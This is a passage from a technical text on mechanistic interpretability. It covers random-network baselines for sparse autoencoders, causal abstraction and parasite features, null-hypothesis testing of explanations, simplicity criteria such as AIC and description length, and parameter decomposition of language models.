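This reply is right about the four labellings that differ only in wording, but wrong about the reading on which $h_1$ has already computed XOR. That reading predicts every answer on ordinary inputs, but an engineer who relied on it to change an answer from yes to no might set $h_1$ to 2 on the input (1, 0), and the counting pair would still answer yes. Requiring correct predictions about interventions too would exclude this case. But the reply would then no longer support tolerating rival explanations, because in this example the stricter requirement rules out every rival that differs in substance.

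With the two circuits, whether the engineer can ignore the surplus depends on the engineer's goal. To make the hand-built network answer yes on (1, 1), the engineer needs to know about only one pair, because giving either the counting pair or the difference pair the values it has on (1, 0) is enough. To stop the network from answering yes on (1, 0) by disabling circuits, the engineer has to know about both pairs, because disabling one leaves the other in place. An engineer who knew only about the counting pair, and had confirmed that it reproduces all four answers, would disable it and find that the network still answered yes.

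To remove an ability from a language model by disabling a circuit, a researcher has to rule out other circuits that provide it, whereas triggering the ability requires only one circuit that works. Ruling out alternatives can take far more interventions than confirming that one circuit works. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads is enough to carry the name of a capital city, and 114,148 to certify that no pair of heads is enough.

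## Explanations that also fit untrained networks

The rival explanations of a logic network describe things that the network computes. An interpretation can fail in a more basic way, by describing structure that comes from the method or the text rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method to a network with random weights. The method should find nothing comparable there if the interpretation describes something learned, but should do about as well as before if the structure comes from elsewhere.

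### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on the activations of individual layers. They did the same for several altered versions of each model. In two of these, they replaced trained weight matrices with random noise of the same mean and variance. One version replaced all the weights, and the other kept the trained embeddings. A third version was the model before its first training step. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

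To score the latents, they had a language model describe each one from the texts on which it was most active. They then showed a language model the description along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and asked whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest Pythia model.

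| Network | What remains from training | Interpretability score | Range of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Well above chance | Grows from layer to layer |
| Random except for embeddings | Embeddings and the scale of the weights | Similar to trained | Narrow, doesn't grow |
| Random everywhere | The scale of the weights | Similar to trained | Narrow, doesn't grow |
| Before training | Nothing | Similar to trained | Narrow, doesn't grow |
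| Control | Everything except the embeddings | Near chance | Wide at every layer |

Reconstruction scores for trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control's. In the smallest models, however, trained networks scored higher than random ones. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

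The last column of the table is based on entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a latent's activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four. A latent that responds to a single word scores well because it is easy to describe, but it shows only that the network can tell words apart, which it can do even with random embeddings. Heap and colleagues don't treat entropy as a direct measure of how abstract a latent is. The control's latents, for example, respond to many different tokens only because the tokens' vectors are noise.

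They suggest two reasons why random networks look so orderly. One is the sparsity of text itself, which random layers preserve. Take the activation (2, 1) from the start, made of 2 units of the elephant direction (0.6, 0.8) and 1 unit of the French direction (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the next layer adds the second entry to the first. The activation becomes (3, 1), the two directions become (1.4, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.6), and

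$$2\,(1.4,\ 0.8)+1\,(0.2,\ -0.6)=(3,\ 1).$$

The strengths are still 2 and 1. Any matrix, trained or not, preserves the sum this way, so a sparse dictionary for one layer gives a sparse dictionary for the next.

The other possible reason is that random layers create sparsity themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output for data with real hidden features. They leave open which reason matters more. The control suggests that the sparsity of the text matters more for the interpretability scores, because passing noise through a network's layers didn't produce readable latents.

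The tests of the atomic theory had not ruled out this explanation, and Heap and colleagues show that it can account for a lot, though not everything. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random networks. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single tokens, so a random network has no easy way to pass them along.

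### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A related check keeps the trained network and randomises the interpreter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had a fixed random dictionary, so only the encoder learned. The second had a fixed random encoder, so only the thresholds and the dictionary learned. The third let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

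Besides reconstruction, they measured how well the latents can be used to edit facts. A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language it gives as French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Random dictionary | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
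| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAE kept near its starting values scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The version that comes closest to full training is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far higher than expected by chance in so many dimensions. Since such an SAE can learn a lot, its good scores are weak evidence about random dictionaries. The versions with a completely random part are a fairer test, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

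Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a random dictionary or encoder are not clearly worse than fully trained ones at sparse probing, which measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as a text's language or sentiment. In one setting, the fully trained SAE and the one with a random dictionary both scored 0.70, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance. A claim that "the SAE has a latent for sentiment" therefore needs a comparison with the best latent of a random SAE of the same size.

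Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, the TopK SAE, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary, although the TopK result shows that this depends on the SAE's design. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but don't reject SAEs themselves.

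### Matching an algorithm to a network

These scores mostly measure what the latents record. A stricter method, such as causal abstraction, might do better at rejecting untrained networks. Causal abstraction requires a high-level algorithm, a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, and a test that swaps values between inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and should answer yes if both pairs match or both mismatch. The correct answer is yes for two circles next to two squares, and also for a circle and a square next to a star and a moon. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results.

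A slightly simplified version of their hand-built network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden neurons:

$$p=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad q=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\quad r=\max(0,\,x_3-x_4),\quad s=\max(0,\,x_4-x_3).$$

The network answers yes if $p+q=r+s$. Under the map, "the first pair matches" is true when $p=q$ and false otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The network computes $p+q=0$ and $r+s=1$, so it answers no. For the swap test, we run the network on a second input whose first pair is (0, 1), which gives $p=0$ and $q=1$, and copy these two values into the first run. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the predicted answer is yes. In the network, both sums are now 1, so it also answers yes. Researchers call the share of swaps that give the predicted answer the interchange-intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

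Trained networks rarely represent a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task matches the algorithm only after they rotate its coordinates. In general, researchers use an invertible function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers. They swap some entries of this list between two inputs, then apply the inverse function to get an ordinary activation. They train the function until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The score therefore depends on the function as well as the network, and a flexible enough function can produce a high score by itself.

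### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible function may serve as the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never lead to the same activation at any layer.
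- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They also prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption.

A network for exclusive or shows how such a match can arise. Its activation for the inputs $a$ and $b$ is $(2a+b,\ 0)$, and it outputs yes when the first entry is between 0.5 and 2.5. The four input pairs give first entries of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it outputs yes only when exactly one input is true. Someone claims that the network first computes "both inputs are true", and then outputs yes if at least one input is true and "both" is false. Their map gives each activation a code made of the value of "both" and the name of the input pair. Swapping the value of "both" produces four codes that no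 input pair produces, so the map can assign them any unused activations.

| "Both" after the swap | Input named in the code | Algorithm predicts | Activation the map assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 0) | No | (4, 0) |
| True | (0, 1) | No | (5, 0) |
| True | (1, 0) | No | (6, 0) |
| False | (1, 1) | Yes | (1.5, 0) |

The network outputs no at 4, 5 and 6 and yes at 1.5, so every swap succeeds. A different algorithm would produce a different table and pass just as easily. The network only has to produce a distinct activation for each input and be able to output both yes and no, because the map supplies the rest of the match.

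Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't show this. On the task with two pairs, flexible nonlinear maps reached a swap accuracy of over 80% in an untrained network with three layers of 16 neurons. They then used sentences that a model should complete with "Mary" or "John", and an algorithm whose only variable is the order in which the names appear. In untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, the swap accuracy was 100% on sentences they hadn't used to train the map.

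These networks violate the last assumption because they can't complete the sentences correctly. They can still pass, since a swap between two different sentences nearly always creates a combination that neither sentence produces. The map can send that combination to an activation that leads to the right name, even if the network gets both original sentences wrong.

No map got much above 50%, which is chance, on one algorithm for the task with two pairs. That algorithm carries a full copy of the first item forward before comparing anything. With only 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map could fit over 99% of them, so it probably failed on the full task because it couldn't store a large enough lookup table. The choice of map also affected where variables seemed to be. Linear maps matched the two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear maps matched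 it almost perfectly in all three.

Philosophers had raised this problem about ordinary physical objects. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, under a loose enough definition, any physical system implements any computation. A rock passes through a series of states, and someone can pair these one by one with the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. It must support counterfactuals, meaning that it would have gone through the correct steps if its input or one of its states had been different. Pairing a rock's states with the steps of a single run doesn't show that the rock meets this condition.

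Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise version of this answer, and the swap test does check counterfactuals. But the table for exclusive or gets every counterfactual right. Chalmers's requirement rules out the rock only if there are also limits on how a system may be divided into parts. Geiger and colleagues accept this, holding that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps, and that less restrictive classes allow more claims about what the system represents.

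### Limiting the map

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps matched the algorithm poorly before training and improved roughly as the model learned the task, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks store all their variables linearly, which is disputed.

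Linearity does not guarantee that a match is real either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps to show that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" to "are". No competent model of English works this way, but the maps still produced strong effects in Pythia-1b.

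Two numbers are enough to see how. Suppose an activation is $(g,\ n)$, where $g$ is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the man gives (−1, −1) and the woman (1, −1). The map changes the coordinates to

$$u=g,\qquad v=n-1.5g.$$

This map is linear and invertible. The man has $u=-1$ and $v=0.5$. Replacing his $u$ with the woman's value of 1 and converting back gives $n=0.5+1.5=2$, so the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives the woman $n=-2.5-1.5=-4$, and the model outputs "is". But the model never uses $g$ to choose a verb. The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, and the researchers call the result a parasite feature.

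This claim is plainly false, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" without intervention. A false claim would be harder to detect in their other main case. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had proposed this variable, but rotations had failed to find it. A rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map of two coordinates found it, with high accuracy on new examples.

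Further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite too. Removing the two dimensions from the activations reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing a random pair did, though other parts of the model may have compensated. The researchers also moved prompts around the plane that the map had found. When they tested a real feature, the subject number that controls verb number, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The prompts with and without a carry instead both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. One direction separated them, and moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. The same method could also tie the carry to changes other than 10.

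Penalizing a map's complexity is another possible remedy. In the 410-million-parameter model, small nonlinear maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the size of the smallest successful map provides information about learning. But researchers would have to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers argued about this for probes for years without settling it. A complexity penalty also would not remove parasites, since the map that found the carry was only slightly more complex than a rotation.

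Requiring success on new inputs rules out lookup tables more effectively, if the inputs are different enough. The perfect scores on untrained models came from new sentences with familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the nonlinear map on entirely different names, it failed on the untrained model. It still scored perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. This result best separates learned structure from structure in the map. Testing on new inputs doesn't expose parasites, because a trained model's direction for gender, or for a carry, also works on new sentences and sums.

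### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false findings.

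*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem in a more serious form. It defines a dead salmon as an explanation that a full analysis produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its examples include the SAEs and alignment maps described above, circuits in random toy networks, and probes that succeed on random embeddings. It also includes saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a classifier and can look just as convincing when the classifier's weights have been randomised.

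Only some of these cases resemble the fish. The paper distinguishes errors from limited data, explanations too crude to fit the network, incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what the claim is about. Correcting for the number of tests addresses the first. A probe on a random network belongs mostly to the last, because the information it finds is real but the network did not learn to compute it.

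The proposed remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. The best explanation has the lowest average error. If several do equally well, like the two pairs of neurons in the exclusive-or network, researchers should report them all. They should also give a range of uncertainty and test the finding against a null hypothesis, an explicit account of how the same result could arise without the claimed mechanism.

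The simplest null hypothesis is a random network with the same architecture. Researchers apply the method to the real network and to $B$ random ones, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three sets of probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Words like "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve information about words. The test measures only what training adds to that information for this kind of probe,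 so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was far too large to be chance. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Since the embeddings were also trained, comparing these networks tests what the later layers contribute, not whether the model learned geography.

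The choice of null hypothesis matters even more for parasite features. A random network can't add, so it has no direction that changes a sum by 10. A search with simple linear maps would probably fail on it, and the carry variable in Llama would then count as a discovery. A more demanding null hypothesis would keep the trained network but test for an algorithm that it certainly doesn't run. If the same search succeeds when the carry is supposed to add some number other than 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries the one.

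## What Occam's razor can decide

Comparing a trained network with random ones can expose an interpretation that would fit anything, but it often leaves several that fit the trained network equally well. Most people then prefer the simplest, though their reasons may differ: a simpler account may be more likely to be true, predict better, or take fewer bits to write down. These reasons can favor different accounts, even of something as simple as a coin.

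### Truth, prediction and code length

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 out of 100 tosses. One account is that the coin is fair. A more flexible account is that it has some fixed chance θ of landing heads, which we must estimate from the tosses.

A Bayesian compares how probable each account made the data. For an account $M$ with an adjustable number θ, this probability is called the evidence:

$$P(D\mid M)=\int P(D\mid\theta,M)\,P(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

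The integral averages the probability of the data $D$ over all values of θ, weighting each value by how plausible it was under the account before the tosses. If all values were equally plausible, the flexible account gives this exact sequence of heads and tails a probability of 7.2 × 10⁻³¹, compared with 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ for the fair coin. The best value, θ = 0.6, makes the sequence over seven times as probable as the fair coin does, but the average also includes values like 0.1 and 0.9, which make it far less probable. The tosses therefore slightly favour the fair coin.

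A simpler interpretation of a network can gain support in the same way. Suppose two circuits store facts about elephants, and we can tell which of 36 equal sectors of a plane each circuit's read direction lies in. If the circuits share one direction, the sectors must match. If each circuit has its own direction, equally likely to lie in any sector, they match with probability 1/36. A match therefore favours the shared direction by 36 to 1, and a mismatch refutes it. But if two interpretations give every possible observation the same probability, no observation can favour either one, so a Bayesian who prefers the simpler one must have given it a higher prior probability.

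The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a different criterion in the 1970s:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln\hat L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $\hat L$ is the probability of the data when those parameters are set to make the data most probable. Lower scores are better. The fair coin scores 138.6 and the flexible account scores 2 + 134.6 = 136.6, so the flexible account does better on Akaike's criterion.

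The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober explained in 1994 why such a penalty makes sense even if the world isn't simple. A flexible account partly fits the noise in the data, so it fits those data better than it will fit new data. Under certain conditions, each adjustable number inflates $\ln\hat L$ by about one on average, and the penalty corrects for this. On their reading, the criterion estimates how well an account will predict new data from the same source, not whether the account is true. If a coin's real chance of heads is 0.501, the claim that it is fair is false but will usually predict new tosses better than an estimate from 100 tosses, which is typically off by 0.05.

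The words "from the same source" matter for interpretability. In the exclusive-or network, one interpretation of the counting pair correctly predicted the network's answer to every ordinary input but failed when someone copied a neuron's value from one run into another. Akaike's criterion, applied to ordinary inputs, could not have revealed this failure.

The third reason treats an account as part of a code for the data. The minimum description length principle prefers the account with the smallest total

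$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the account and $L(D\mid M)$ is the number needed to state the data once the account is known. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The tosses take 100 bits if the coin is fair. They take only 97.1 if θ is 0.6, but stating θ as a whole percentage takes another 7, for a total of 104.1. The fair coin gives the shorter code.

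So one criterion favors the flexible account and two favor the fair coin, even though the arithmetic is correct for all three. In Bayesian terms, the account with the shortest total code is also the most probable one if each account's prior probability is $2^{-L(M)}$. But this is a reason to prefer the shortest code only if you already believe that accounts with short descriptions are more likely to be true.

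### Bits and dictionary sizes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations by transmitting the decoder once and the latent values for each activation. The best SAE is the one that takes the fewest bits to send while keeping the error below a chosen limit.

For each active latent, the sender has to say which of the $D$ latents it is and how strong it is. If $L_0$ latents are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, an activation takes at most about

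$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. A published SAE for GPT-2 small has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Naming a latent would then take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.) The SAE has the shortest code either way, though it has the advantage of being less accurate. It captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

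These figures leave out the decoder, on the grounds that its share of the total bits becomes negligible as the number of activations grows. This is true only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. A dictionary could memorise a billion recorded activations by giving each its own latent. Without the decoder, this takes 37 bits per activation, 30 to identify the latent and 7 to record its strength. But the decoder would have to store a billion directions of 768 numbers each. Including them raises the total to about 5,413 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the activations directly.

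Description length can disagree with sparsity even when the decoder's cost doesn't matter. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about elephants. One SAE has a latent for each property. Another has three latents, for French only, elephants only, and both. Reporting whether a latent with probability $p$ is active takes an average of

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which gives the following totals.

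| Share of texts with both properties | Active latents, two-latent SAE | Active latents, three-latent SAE | Bits, two-latent SAE | Bits, three-latent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Sparsity favours three latents whether the two properties, French and elephants, are independent or usually occur together. Description length favours two latents when the properties are independent and three when they usually occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a principled limit on feature splitting. But how often the properties occur together is a fact about the texts, and a network could write them separately in either case.

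The difference is clearer with hierarchies. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A sparse SAE would learn "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together, and encoding these two latents takes 0.94 bits. Reporting "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.92 bits. The hierarchical code is never longer, but a sparsity penalty always disfavors it because it activates more latents on average.

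Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think a short code is enough for understanding, since a compressed file is short too. They also require that people be able to interpret each latent separately and then combine the interpretations, a property they call independent additivity.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents learned almost complete digits, much like memorised examples. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. But they trained the SAEs on the images themselves rather than on a network's activations. The result therefore shows that strokes are an efficient code for handwriting, but a network that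 recognises digits might use something else.

### Eggs, cubes and memorised pictures

Lawrence Chan gives an example of how a push for sparsity can lead to memorisation. A network sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer represents the colour and the shape, which the next layer uses to name the object. If we think of the network as a program, the earlier layer has two important variables. But we could also describe it with four latents, one per kind of object, or with twenty, one for each picture tested.

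The two-variable description uses both variables for every picture, while the others need only one latent per picture. The layer also records minor clues, such as a furry surface, which makes a blue egg more likely. The two main variables leave these clues out. Four latents can capture their average for each kind of object, and twenty can reproduce every picture exactly. An SAE could therefore move from two latents to four and then to twenty as it gets wider. A sparsity penalty would not prevent this, because the larger codes use one latent per picture, which is the fewest an active code can use.

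Memorisation takes more bits once the dictionary is counted. Suppose the layer has 100 entries of 8 bits each, so a direction takes 800 bits. The dictionaries then take 1,600, 3,200 and 16,000 bits. If each picture occurs once, memorising all twenty gives a shorter code than the two variables only if the details the variables omit would take more than about 720 bits per picture, out of 800 for the whole activation. If each picture occurs a hundred times, that threshold falls to about 10 bits, even though the network's algorithm is the same.

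Chan doesn't regard the longer lists as mistakes. If the network treats all blue eggs similarly, someone looking for errors can test four groups instead of every possible picture. And some knowledge, such as celebrities' dates of birth, may have no shorter description than a list.

### The price of an elephant

In Bushnaq's example of a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, we can calculate the length of each description. With 8 bits per number, an activation that contains one animal takes about 18 bits to describe by animal, 10 to name it and 8 to give its strength. Giving all fifty attribute values instead takes 400 bits. But the dictionary of a thousand animal directions, with fifty numbers each, takes 400,000 bits, while the dictionary of fifty attribute directions takes only 20,000. The attribute description is therefore shorter in total at first, but it needs 382 more bits for each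 activation, so the animal description becomes shorter after about 995 activations.

A language model processes far more than 995 texts about animals, so the calculation favours the animals, but only for describing activations. Describing the circuits that read those activations gives a different answer.

| What we describe | Bits using animals | Bits using attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One activation with one animal | 18 | 400 |
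| The dictionary | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| The read direction of a circuit for facts about one animal | 18 | 400 |
| The read direction of a circuit that uses one attribute | 8,000 | 14 |

Whether animal directions or attributes give the shorter description depends on the circuit. Describing the circuit that recalls what elephants fear takes 18 bits if we name the elephant direction and 400 if we list fifty attributes. For a circuit that reads size, naming the attribute takes 14 bits, while listing the circuit's response to each of the thousand animals takes 8,000.

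We can also use both vocabularies, adding one bit per circuit to mark which one it uses, because a list of circuits, unlike a dictionary, doesn't have to add up to the activation. If the model has 10,000 circuits for facts about animals and 1,000 that read attributes, describing them all takes about 8.6 million bits with the animal vocabulary alone, 4.0 million with the attribute vocabulary alone, and 0.6 million with both.

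Defining an animal direction takes 400 bits, and each circuit that uses it saves 381, so the direction is worth defining once two circuits share it. If every elephant circuit instead reads its own mixture of attributes, as the critics might expect, defining the direction saves nothing. Applying Occam's razor here therefore requires first checking the weights to see whether circuits share the direction.

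### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Bushnaq would find the circuits in his example with parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) derive three requirements for these components from description length. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

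The simplest kind of component reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. Consider the bunny from earlier, with cute = (1, 0), furry = (0, 1) and bunny = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a layer has one neuron for a fact about bunnies and one that responds to cuteness. Its weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

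One component reads bunny and the other reads cuteness. For the activation (0.8, 0.6), they give the neurons the correct readings, 1 and 0.8. Nothing is counted twice, because the components have to add up to the weights, not to the activation.

We could also split the same matrix into a component that reads cuteness and one that reads furriness, with both writing to the bunny neuron. The method chooses between the splits by how many components each input needs. Suppose each neuron responds only if its input is above 0.9. For a bunny, the split into bunny and cuteness needs only the bunny component, since a cuteness reading of 0.8 has no effect. The split into cuteness and furriness needs both components, because they supply 0.64 and 0.36 of the bunny neuron's input and neither is enough alone. The method would prefer the bunny component because of how the network uses the readings.

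In the first version of their method, Braun and colleagues estimated how much each component affected the output for each input, then kept the most influential ones and trained them to reproduce the output. They tested this on toy networks with known mechanisms. In one network, which represents 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones, though they were about 6% too short. In another, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function even though the functions share neurons, but some components also contained part of a second function. The method took a lot of compute and needed careful tuning, including a good guess at how many components to keep.

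Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this guess with a test. They split each weight matrix $W$ into simple components of the kind in the example, called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top},$$

where $V_c$ is a read direction and $U_c$ a write direction. A second network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance $g_c$ for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

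$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent, with $g_c=1$, always stays on. An unimportant one, with $g_c=0$, can take any strength from off to fully on, and the output should stay the same. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

The random strengths prevent cheating. Without them, someone could invent a separate component for every input, train each to give the right output, and add one last component to make the total match the weights. Switching on one component at a time would work perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. If the other components can come on at any strength, they ruin the output. For the same reason, splitting a real mechanism into many narrow copies brings little benefit.

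*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the approach to small transformers. Then Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights, apart from the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. They minimised

$$\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\text{remainder}},$$

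where the β's are adjustable weights. The random term measures how much the output changes when unimportant subcomponents have random strengths. The adversarial term measures the same change when an optimiser searches for the most damaging strengths. The importance term keeps the number of important subcomponents low, and the remainder term keeps their sum close to the original weights.

The frequency term discourages combining unrelated jobs in one subcomponent. It is roughly $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that matters at $n$ positions in the text. This comes to about 4,480 for one subcomponent that matters at 500 positions, but about 3,990 in total for two that matter at 250 each, so splitting the subcomponent reduces the term. The researchers also justify the term by description length, because errors in a frequently used component do more damage, so it has to be specified more precisely.

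### What the language model showed

The decomposition found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position. Keeping only the important ones raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the model had reached after 12% of its training compute. So the short description captures much of what the model does, but not its later refinements.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. When they gave the transcoders more latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion. When they gave their method up to eight times more subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. People had hoped for this stability from SAEs. The amount of splitting no longer depends on the size the researcher chooses, though it can still reflect the method's objective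 as well as the network.

The adversarial tests were less encouraging. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the output's KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of the distance between predictions, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents could destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can always add up tiny interference from circuits that aren't really in use. But they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

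In one editing test, the researchers changed a single subcomponent's output so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked with limited side effects, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

Some of the subcomponents look like the two levels in the animals example. In one attention layer, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to "there", "here" and "it". Both work with a third that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". When the model closes an angle bracket, some subcomponents respond specifically to opening angle brackets and others to any opening bracket or delimiter. Circuits in a real model therefore seem to use both specific items and broader categories.

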